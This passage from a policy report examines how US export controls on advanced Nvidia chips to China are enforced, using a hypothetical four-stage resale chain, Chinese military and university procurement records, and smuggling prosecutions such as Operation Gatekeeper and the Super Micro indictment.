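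BIS made part of this compulsory in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the seller knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to a Chinese-headquartered company. Servers with that much computing power draw a little under a megawatt. The seller must find out how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must also tell the recipient that starting to supply this much computing to a Chinese company later would need a licence.

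Lawyers differ on what follows if a buyer refuses to answer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the refusal a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also calls it a warning sign. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use. If the seller can get the answer elsewhere, for example from company registers, it could then ship on the milder reading, but on the stricter one it might have to persuade BIS that the presumption was wrong. A seller that ships without an answer runs a serious legal risk on both readings.

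### One server, four sales

A hypothetical order shows where these checks stop working. Suppose Nvidia sells eight H200 chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into a server. The server maker sells the server to a distributor in Malaysia, which sells it to a reseller in China, which sells it to Northwestern Polytechnical University.

When Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, it is dealing with a large company that has a real factory, a long record of purchases and headquarters in Taiwan. A list search finds nothing. Nvidia can ask who will buy the finished servers, but the server maker may be building for stock and not know yet. The chips stay under US export controls after the server maker puts them into a foreign-made server, as the National Law Review article notes. In June 2026, BIS also confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of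 License Requirements* that its guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers applies to servers as well as to the chips inside them. The server maker therefore has to screen the next buyer, and Nvidia depends on what the server maker tells it.

**The server maker to the distributor.** The server maker has to judge a trading company that it may know only through emails and a website. Most of the May 2025 red flags were written for this kind of sale. The server maker can check when the distributor was founded, what else it sells, who owns it and where it will install the server. Ownership matters because a location outside China is not enough to clear a buyer, as National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) points out.

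The server maker cannot see the distributor's order book, so if the distributor names a real Malaysian data centre as the end user and someone there confirms it, the paperwork will look normal. The sale is still illegal without a licence if the real buyer is Chinese. According to Holland & Knight, BIS said in November 2026 that its controls on buyers headquartered in China had always covered indirect purchases, and that companies in violation should report themselves.

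Until that month, the server maker could have shipped to an independent Malaysian distributor without a licence if it had no reason to suspect a Chinese buyer. It now needs one, unless the final recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States. Sellers that use this exemption must send BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users and the number of items. When a licence is required, a BIS licensing officer sees the distributor's claims before the server ships and can compare them with intelligence and earlier applications, which the server maker cannot do. But if the distributor's story is new and consistent, the officer may be no better able to test it than the server maker.

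When the distributor sells to the reseller, it knows that the server is going to China, so it needs a licence whatever the reseller says about the end user. Screening contributes little at this point, because an honest distributor will apply for a licence or turn down the order, while a dishonest one will ship without a licence. The outcome depends on whether the server maker judged the distributor correctly. US prosecutors have alleged this kind of route in several recent smuggling cases, in which intermediaries in other countries hid the Chinese destination (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

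The server could also reach China lawfully if BIS licensed the sale to a commercial importer. The importer would then have to vet its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

The reseller that supplies the university is probably answering a tender with the university's name on it, so it can identify the buyer without relying on red flags. It could search the Consolidated Screening List in a minute. It knows more about the end user than any other seller in the chain but has the least reason to act on that knowledge.

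### Why a resale inside China is hard to police

The last sale is an in-country transfer, so the reseller needs a US licence for it even though the server stays in the country. The reseller would also break General Prohibition 10 if it knew the server had been smuggled, as would the university if it bought or used the server knowing this.

US investigators struggle to find out about the sale and punish anyone for it, because they have no power to search a warehouse in Shenzhen or seize a server in Xi'an. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, so even a reseller willing to cooperate could get into trouble at home. The United States can still act against resellers who travel, keep money abroad or buy from suppliers who care about US penalties.

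Investigators have a better chance of working backwards from a server in China. If they learn its serial number, they can ask the manufacturer who bought it and then question each later owner outside China. A repair request from China can also alert a manufacturer to a diverted machine, and General Prohibition 10 would then bar the manufacturer from repairing it. Resellers can avoid this by doing the repairs themselves or by sending parts back through the country where the server was first sold.

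Public procurement records also help. If a supplier read a Chinese award notice naming a reseller, a university and an Nvidia chip, and kept selling to the reseller, it would struggle to claim it had no reason for suspicion.

### Government inspections

BIS also does its own inspections, known as end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, officials visit the proposed recipient while BIS is considering an application, to find out whether the company exists and does the business it claims. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after delivery and ask to see the goods. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to US embassies and consulates, do much of this work, with help from other embassy staff and visiting agents.

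In 2024 there were only about a dozen of these officers worldwide, including some in Beijing and Hong Kong. BIS was completing more than 1,000 checks a year around then, but that total covers every kind of controlled item, such as machine tools and aircraft parts, so the number of checks on AI chips cannot be determined from it. Both figures predate the January 2026 decision to consider H200 licences for China, which may have given inspectors many more sites to visit.

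US officials need the Chinese government's consent to inspect a site in China. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, sends its own officials along, and can refuse or delay a check. The company also knows that inspectors are coming, and with enough warning it can tidy up its records or borrow equipment that it is supposed to have.

If BIS cannot confirm that a foreign company is genuine, for reasons outside the US government's control, it can put the company on the Unverified List. This list is milder than the Entity List and does not ban sales. Sellers can no longer use licence exceptions for that customer, and they must get a signed statement about the end use before shipping goods that need no licence. A listing adds little to the controls on an H200, since every buyer in China already needs a licence for one. It affects a company's orders for ordinary electronics more,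 and it warns every seller who runs a list search.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* outlines the policy BIS has followed since October 2022 when a government blocks inspections. If the government still prevents a check 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List. The threat seems to have worked for a time, as BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List in August 2023 after verifying them.

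The November 2026 rule puts similar pressure on other governments. When BIS reviews licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it will consider how well each country cooperates on enforcement. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status in the US export control system.

Inspections work best when someone has declared the buyer. A licensed H200 has a named recipient and an address in China, so BIS can ask to see it. The only declared address for the smuggled server in the example is in Malaysia. An inspector who went there might find the server missing, and BIS could then go after the distributor, but by then the server could be running in Xi'an. Even if a server is at its declared address, the inspector sees it for only one day and has to rely on the operator's records to learn who logs in.

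## What Chinese tenders and contracts show

US inspectors rarely see inside Chinese university or military laboratories, so researchers outside China study procurement documents instead. Chinese public bodies, including parts of the PLA, publish tenders for much of what they want to buy and often name the winning company. In an early search for the New York Times, C4ADS (2024), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 of these documents. It identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of Nvidia chips that the October 2022 controls had restricted. Several more studies followed in 2025 and 2026.

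### How a purchase becomes public

Chinese universities and government offices buy under the Government Procurement Law. The PLA has its own purchasing rules and procurement website, but orders go through similar stages in both systems.

| Document | What it usually contains | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent | A planned purchase and a rough budget | The organisation is planning to buy | Whether it will go ahead |
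| Tender or request for quotations | Specifications, budget and deadline | The organisation wants goods of this kind | Whether anyone can supply them |
| Award notice | The winner and the price, often with model and quantity | A named company has offered to supply the goods | Whether the goods arrived |
| Contract | Terms and delivery date | The company has a binding duty to supply | Whether it did so |
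| Acceptance report | The buyer's confirmation after checking the goods | The buyer says it received them | Where the goods came from |

Buyers seldom publish the acceptance report, so most research can trace a purchase only as far as the award notice or the contract. An award is still stronger evidence than a tender. Reuters notes that Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. A university that picks a small reseller should therefore have seen some evidence that the reseller could find the chips.

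These checks can fail. In February 2026 the PLA's procurement website announced a one-year ban on Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company with 266 employees, for submitting falsified bidding documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as common in PLA procurement. Small companies also have good reason to bid for orders they may struggle to fill. According to McFaul and colleagues, a firm that completes one public military contract can gain access to invitation-only work, which often pays better than civilian sales.

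The number of documents does not show how many purchases were made. One order can produce a notice of intent, a tender, a second tender if the first attracts no suitable bid, and an award. A classified order may produce no public document.

### What the armed forces have asked for

The longest record of military requests for chips comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including PLA units, defence universities, state-owned enterprises, commercial intermediaries and shell companies.

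In records from 2019 to 2025, PLA units and military academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, according to The Wire China, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports more than 500 requests for Nvidia chips, including some that described a chip's specifications without naming it. Nearly every branch of the armed forces appears in the records. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber warfare and reconnaissance, bought more American AI technology than any other branch.

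Some of the 540 requests predate the controls on the A100 in 2022 and the A800 in 2023, when suppliers could still find these chips on the open market. Requests made after October 2023 are better evidence of evasion, and Costello found that such requests continued.

The records document suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, not the deliveries themselves, as the New York Times points out. Costello's statement to the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military therefore goes further than the records allow. Later coverage often missed this distinction, as in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. It would be surprising if every supplier had failed to deliver over six years, but the records cannot show how many succeeded.

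Contracts can reveal little about chip purchases. In late 2022 a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing, now part of the Cyberspace Force, awarded a construction contract worth 2.56 million yuan to a telecoms design institute from Liaoning province. The contract required the institute to deliver four Nvidia workstations, among other items. A search for chip purchases could easily miss such a contract, and a workstation may not contain a restricted chip.

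Another company, Sitonholy (Tianjin) Technology, won a 780,000-yuan contract in 2022 to supply data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. Sitonholy was an "elite partner" of Nvidia at the time. The Wire China found no record of whether it fulfilled the contract. The US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring US goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Nvidia says it has not done business with the company for several years.

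Failed tenders are also evidence of how the controls affected the military. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, has been on the US blacklist since 2019. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, some of its tenders for American AI hardware did not lead to a purchase, and it had to reissue them in another form. Costello estimates the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and partly by using new kinds of suppliers. He concludes that the controls slowed the PLA but did not stop it.

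CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers a wider range of military requests, drawing on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CSET used keywords and an OpenAI language model to find the relevant documents, translated them with the same model, and checked a subset by hand against the Chinese originals. The requests covered tasks such as tracking ships, analysing intelligence and controlling drones. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out ideas before committing to them. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems.

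The study covers chips in less detail because Probasco and colleagues left most requests for semiconductors for later research. They report only that the PLA was seeking advanced chips from Nvidia and its US rival AMD. They also cannot tell which requests led to a working system. The original documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so readers have to contact the researchers to check a particular request.

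In April 2026, two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which refers to hundreds of PLA requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Some were for chips not subject to US export controls. Many documents in their collection also require Chinese technology, in line with Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate how widely the PLA uses American chips.

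McFaul and Bresnick also describe how the PLA can benefit from US chips it never receives. Chinese companies train language models on the chips, and the PLA then buys systems that run those models. In March 2025, for example, a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber-training system that could work with DeepSeek's models. Screening the PLA's own chip orders would not prevent this, because the chips stay with the civilian developer.

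### Who wins the contracts

CSET's first study, *Pulling Back the Curtain*, looks at award notices instead of requests, so it comes closer to showing who supplies the PLA. McFaul and colleagues found that 3,789 organisations bid for the 2,857 AI-related contracts and 1,560 won at least one. The top 25 won 23% of the contracts. The 2,090 notices that list prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract, although most contracts were smaller.

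The number of notices published between May and December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. CSET could not compare the full years because it lacks a set of notices from early 2023. Its definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual reality and data labelling as well as chips, so the totals don't measure how much restricted hardware the PLA ordered.

In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's public directory of more than 120 partners in China with WireScreen's database of procurement records. It found that at least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations with military ties. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and a PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan.

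The review counted contracts whether or not they included Nvidia products. Shandong Yiran Information Technology, which had supplied the navy's aviation university and an unnamed military unit, told The Wire China that none of those deals involved Nvidia products. Partners can also legally sell listed universities some weaker Nvidia products made outside the United States. Nvidia said companies are free to join its partner network and that membership does not mean they receive products from Nvidia.

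Some contracts are closer to the sales that US officials worry about. Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou), a subsidiary of a Taiwan-listed company, won more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four of the Seven Sons between 2023 and July 2026. The largest, worth 3.25 million yuan, was to supply Nanjing University of Science and Technology with servers whose chips matched Nvidia specifications. The records do not show whether Amax delivered them.

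Shanghai Pusai Electronics, a company with 13 employees, won a 90,000-yuan order in 2024 to supply a single workstation to a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. The company advertised servers compatible with the A100 and H100, but the records do not show what was in the workstation.

### Universities and research institutes

Civilian institutions order restricted chips more openly. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 fact sheet from C4ADS, covers procurement contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. It reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or roughly 213,000 yuan each. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and its fuller September report, C4ADS (2026), argues that the true number is almost certainly higher.

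Only one of the fact sheet's four examples is an awarded contract for a named restricted processor. In that contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, ordered four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely, but it had not yet awarded the contract. The other two contracts had been awarded, one for a hospital computing system at Peking University that included restricted networking equipment and one for a facial-recognition server at Minzu University of China.

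C4ADS says that universities use their academic status to justify imports and that buyers often hide restricted chips inside large orders. Its four examples show bundling but not an intention to hide anything, and hospitals and universities often buy computers, storage and networking as a package. The buyers in these examples also have at most indirect military ties. C4ADS's claim that bundling makes chips harder for US officials to spot is better supported.

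WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examined 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, and found contract awards for the A100, the H100 and Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card between November 2025 and May 2026. Some suppliers were established AI companies and others had only recently been founded. Several had dealings with defence universities or military organisations, which is a reason to look more closely at them, but the records do not show that Tsinghua's chips reached other organisations.

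Researchers' own statements are sometimes better evidence that an institution has chips than its purchasing records. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s, according to NDTV's summary of an earlier Reuters review. Scientists from four Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, wrote in a paper that they had used four H200s to train a program that detects AI-generated images. Such a paper shows that the researchers had access to working chips, though they may have rented them.

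### Tenders for "domestic" chips

Some buyers avoid naming Nvidia in their tenders. In April 2026 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, a study of such tenders by Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau. The study covers documents dated October to December 2025 from at least seven institutions on a Chinese tender website, according to Live in the Future's online article *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200*.

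The method is to compare the specifications in a tender with manufacturers' data sheets. Several universities asked for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, which are the H200's figures. Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes, and its 910C, which the article leaves out, has 128. Huawei had announced a chip with 144 gigabytes, but it was not yet on sale, so a supplier could not have met these specifications with a Chinese chip.

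Other buyers asked for the H20 but specified performance that it cannot reach. Henan University of Economics and Law did this, as did China National Nuclear Corporation in October 2025. The latter is a state-owned group that the US Treasury lists as part of China's military-industrial complex, and it is the clearest military-linked buyer that the article names.

A buyer may have innocent reasons for leaving out the brand. China's procurement regulations generally forbid public buyers from restricting a tender to one brand, so tenders normally list specifications, which a purchasing officer may copy from a product page. The word "domestic" is harder to explain. Beijing has been pressing public bodies to buy Chinese chips, and Trivium China, a research firm, relayed a report in December 2025 that the government had added Huawei and Cambricon processors to an official purchasing list. A university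 that needs an H200 for its software might therefore write "domestic" to satisfy its own administrators, without thinking about US investigators.

Costello found procurement records in which American accelerators were disguised inside "domestic" Chinese server systems. The "domestic" label can be partly true, because a server can come from a Chinese factory and still contain eight Nvidia chips.

The article lists Jilin University and Zhejiang University of Technology both among the institutions that asked for "domestic" chips and among those that openly named the H200. The universities may have issued several documents, or one of the listings may be a mistake. The tenders are good evidence of what the buyers wanted but weaker evidence of why they described it as they did, and they do not show that anyone supplied an H200.

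### Northwestern Polytechnical University in 2026

Records that Reuters reviewed in November 2026 show that, over most of a year, the military-linked Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s and signed five contracts to rent computing power.

| Date | Buyer within the university | Chips | Price (yuan) | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Cybersecurity school | Server with eight H200s, rented for seven months | 441,700 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
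| January | Cybersecurity school | Server with eight H200s, rented for seven months | 441,000 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| 2026 | Not reported | Eight A100s, rented | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2026 | Not reported | Eight A800s, rented | Not reported | Not reported |
| April | Another university institute | At least 24 A100s, as a computing service | 375,000 | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |
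| October | Management school | Two H200s, purchased | 874,700 | Not reported |

The university recorded the October purchase on its website on 21 October. Reuters could not find contact details for the supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The rental contracts went to several little-known Chinese technology companies that Reuters does not name. The records contained little information about where the processors had come from or where the rented servers were, and the university did not respond to requests for comment.

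Together, the five contracts gave the university access to at least 56 chips, compared with the two it bought. The H200 rentals cost about 55,000 yuan per chip for seven months, or roughly 11 yuan per chip-hour if the servers ran around the clock. The university does not seem to have paid much extra for being on a US blacklist, since a supplier quoted the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences 10 yuan per chip-hour for H800s in 2026.

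The two purchased H200s cost about 437,000 yuan ($61,500) each, enough to rent one for more than four and a half years at the January price. The purchase price may also have covered a host computer or installation. Even so, buying makes most sense for a department that expects to use its chips for years or wants to keep its data on site.

The October record lists the supplier, chip, quantity and price, but it is not independent confirmation that two genuine H200s reached the management school. The rental records are harder to verify because the university receives remote computing time rather than a chip, so it has to trust the provider's description of the hardware or test its speed.

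### Small orders and unfamiliar suppliers

Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase is typical in size. Reuters gives details of five other outright purchases in 2026:

| Buyer | Month | Chips | Price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen-based public institution | January | Six A100s | 484,800 | 80,800 |
| Beihang University | April | Four A800s | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | June | Server with one H100 | 355,000 | 355,000, including the server |
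| Wuhan University of Technology | Not reported | Four A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 |
| Shenzhen University | September | Three H100s | 769,800 | 256,600 |

Northwestern Polytechnical's two H200s bring the total to 20 chips in six orders. Only two of the buyers, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the Seven Sons, and together they ordered six of the chips. These would be far too few chips to train a leading language model, and Nvidia disputes that such numbers matter to the Chinese military. But a laboratory can do a good deal with four or eight chips when adapting an existing model or running simulations.

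The orders researchers find are small partly because they search public records. A company that builds a large data centre with its own money does not have to publish a tender, so these records mostly cover departments spending modest grants. A buyer may also split a large requirement into several orders. The two almost identical H200 contracts that the cybersecurity school awarded in January could be an example, though they could also come from separate research groups with separate budgets.

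Unfamiliar suppliers appear in nearly every study. Bidders in WireScreen's records range from traditional defence suppliers to firms with a single employee, and C4ADS found that regional resellers without an established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled university orders. The Wire China's list of official partners shows that recognised companies compete for the same customers. Reuters has also reported that universities obtained restricted chips inside servers from the US company Super Micro, a route that Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, mentions too. A supplier's obscurity is therefore a red flag, but screening only obscure suppliers would miss part of the trade.

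The evidence on renting is mixed. Costello reports that PLA-linked research institutes increasingly rented remote access to chips from commercial data centres. But McFaul and Bresnick found that when the PLA itself requested US computing power, it still most often sought to buy it directly, though several requests were for cloud services. In July 2024, for instance, one unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Northwestern Polytechnical rented far more chips than it bought in 2026, and Bloomberg found at least seven universities that support the armed forces and defence industry seeking access to H200s. Renting seems to be growing fastest among universities, but nobody has published a yearly count that could confirm this.

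### Documented and inferred uses

Most procurement records do not explain what the buyer will do with a chip. Some name a task, and analysts then suggest a military purpose for it. The table lists the named task and the suggested purpose separately because they are easy to confuse.

| Request | Documented use | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber unit in Beijing, January 2024: four servers with A100s | Running hashcat, a password-cracking program | Breaking into protected accounts, according to Costello |
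| PLA research laboratory, May 2025: sixteen H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with Chinese language models | Hiding or detecting aircraft and ships |
| PLA request, July 2025: server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | Modelling weapons, among many other tasks, according to McFaul and Bresnick |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, date not reported: servers matching Nvidia specifications | Processing data collected by drones | Military reconnaissance |
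| Northwestern Polytechnical, April 2026: at least 24 A100s | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations | Designing aircraft or missiles |

The most direct request came from a military cyber unit, whose tender required servers that support hashcat. This program recovers passwords by making enormous numbers of guesses, which an AI chip can test in parallel. The unit may have wanted to test the strength of the PLA's own passwords, but it is reasonable to infer that it wanted to break into other people's accounts. Costello's further suggestion that the unit might train an AI system to hack is more speculative.

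The laboratory's request for H100s also specifies the work, which involves electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. These determine how an object appears to radar and heat sensors, so models of them would help both to hide a ship and to find one. McFaul and Bresnick do not connect the request to a particular weapon.

The evidence of defence use is weaker for the university. Engineers use fluid-dynamics software for missiles, car bodies and wind turbines, and drones collect data about both crops and enemy positions. Northwestern Polytechnical's research on military aircraft makes a defence use plausible but does not prove one for either contract. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are training methods and do not indicate what the model does. The management school's two H200s have no documented use.

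A buyer's wider mission also doesn't establish what it wanted the chips for. The New York Times reports that the units seeking Nvidia chips include some that work on simulations of nuclear explosions, but they might have requested the chips for that work or for something else. The newspaper also says it is unclear whether some military organisations wanted to take Nvidia chips apart to study their weaknesses or copy them.

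Some requests show more clearly how the PLA would use the hardware. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which relays another outlet's reporting, describes notices in which the PLA sought four RTX 6000 graphics cards for an "intelligent decision-making" system and at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek's largest model. Requests for H100s required the supplier to deliver them in their original packaging and install them on site. These conditions suggest that the buyers were worried about used or counterfeit goods, an understandable concern when official distributors cannot sell the chip.

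### Gaps in the records

It is tempting to add up the totals from these studies, but they count different things and partly cover the same documents.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Stage of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello | 2019 to 2025 | Military and government records on advanced computing | Requests and awards |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | AI-related PLA contracts | Awards |
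| Probasco and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | AI-related PLA requests | Requests |
| The Wire China, on Nvidia partners | 2022 to July 2026 | Nvidia partners that won bids from military-linked buyers | Awards |
| C4ADS | July 2025 to January 2026 | Restricted chips named in university and institute records | Mainly awards |
| Cheung and Lau | October to December 2025 | Institutions whose specifications matched Nvidia chips | Requests |
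| Reuters | 2026 | Procurement and corporate records on restricted chips and rentals | Mainly awards |

The same 2023 PLA tender could appear in both Costello's records and CSET's. Such duplicates are hard for outsiders to remove because WireScreen provides Costello's full report, and C4ADS its underlying documents, only on request. The Wire China's review used WireScreen's database, so it does not independently confirm WireScreen's data.

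Researchers overstate supply if they count tenders that failed or awards that the winner never fulfilled. They can also understate it by missing classified purchases, purchases by private companies that do not publish tenders, chips bundled into building contracts, and orders that describe an H200 without naming it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and no study has a list of confirmed deliveries to measure them against.

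Publishing research on these tenders may change what later ones reveal. Official notices already conceal some buyers' names, which The Wire China treats as a likely sign of a sensitive state organisation, and the requests CSET studied have gone offline. Buyers who know that foreign analysts read their tenders can stop naming Nvidia or stop publishing. If the number of visible requests for American chips falls in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the PLA wants fewer of them or has become more careful about asking.

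## How restricted chips reach buyers through resellers

Chinese award notices usually name a reseller inside China, but they rarely show where the reseller got its chips. Some resellers may be selling stock that Chinese companies bought before the US controls. Others may be selling chips that smugglers diverted through third countries. Since January 2026, a reseller could also get an H200 from a Chinese importer that breaks the terms of its licence. Court cases describe the smuggling in detail and procurement records show the last sale, but very few documents trace a chip from the smuggler to that sale.

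### Old stock or new imports

The model of a chip is a rough guide to its origin. Nvidia could sell the A100 to unlisted Chinese buyers until late August 2022, when the US government told it by letter that it needed a licence. It could sell them the A800 until October 2023. The general rules, which set the dates in the table below, applied to other sellers a few weeks later each time. A reseller that offers either chip today may be clearing old stock or selling parts from a data centre that has moved to newer hardware. Chinese buyers had almost no chance to stock up on the H100, which Nvidia released in the year the controls began, and no chance to stock up on the H200.

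| Chip | When unlisted buyers in China could get it without a US licence | Likely source of one on sale in China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | Old stock, second-hand parts or smuggling |
| A800 | 2022 to November 2023 | Old stock or second-hand parts, since Nvidia made it for China |
| H100 | Hardly at all | Smuggling |
| H200 | Never | Smuggling, or a leak from a licensed import |

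The six outright purchases that Reuters listed for 2026 cover 20 chips. Fourteen were A100s or A800s, which could have come from old stock. The other six were H100s or H200s, which, if they exist, almost certainly entered China after the controls began. Northwestern Polytechnical ordered two of those six. Wuhan University of Technology and Shenzhen University, which are not among the Seven Sons, ordered the other four.

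The licence rules on resale inside China also cover chips that were already there when the controls took effect, but no seller outside China takes part in these sales, so none can stop them. It is unclear how many A100s and A800s were in China at that point, or how long that supply will last.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 US prosecutors unsealed a group of smuggling cases called Operation Gatekeeper. The first person convicted was Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

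Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, according to his plea agreement, as reported by The Wire China. He had founded his company, Hao Global, in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, and it operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

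Screening failed at the check on a domestic customer. Lenovo was selling to a Texas company, so the sale needed no export licence. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the goods could not leave the country without one, then exported them. Lenovo told The Wire China that the buyer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and there is no suggestion in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The buyer had been registered long enough to pass a check for newly created companies. Such a large first order from a business with no trading history should still have prompted questions, although BIS did not publish its specific red flags for AI chips until May 2025, when the scheme was already ending.

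The first consignment, worth $10.8 million and described in its shipping papers as computer servers, left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta the following February. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, and Ganjei said law enforcement had kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving. The $160 million in most headlines is therefore the value of Hsu's orders. At the average price in his agreement, $50 million would have bought about 2,200 chips.

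Prosecutors also charged two men over related shipments. Fanyue Gong owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large IT company based in Beijing. They allegedly worked, independently of each other, with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. The complaint against Gong alleges that intermediaries obtained Nvidia chips by telling sellers that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. It also alleges that workers then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and that the export papers listed generic computer parts.

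An undercover agent watched chips being relabelled at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed that the inspectors should not mention China. He also allegedly discussed a false story to persuade the authorities to release detained goods. Prosecutors date the scheme to at least November 2023, according to The Standard's *US Justice Department accuses two Chinese men*.

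Gong and Yuan were in custody when prosecutors announced the charges against them. The court had set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, still listed that date in late January, but it is unclear whether the hearing went ahead.

None of this identifies a military user. Hsu sold to Chinese businesses, according to the plea agreement that CyberScoop cites. Ganjei stressed that the chips could help design weapons and operate drones, but that is true of any H100. KEDT notes that prosecutors did not speculate about whether a foreign government was involved or what the buyers did with the chips.

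### The Super Micro case

A much larger case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the company. The company is not a defendant, as it noted the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

| Defendant | Position | State of the case, early December 2026 |
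|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice-president until the indictment | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Manager in the Taiwan office | Fugitive when the indictment was unsealed, and still one in October |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and alleged "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |

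The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of an unnamed company in South-East Asia to order servers as if for its own use. According to the department, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to the buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, though nobody involved had a licence to do so.

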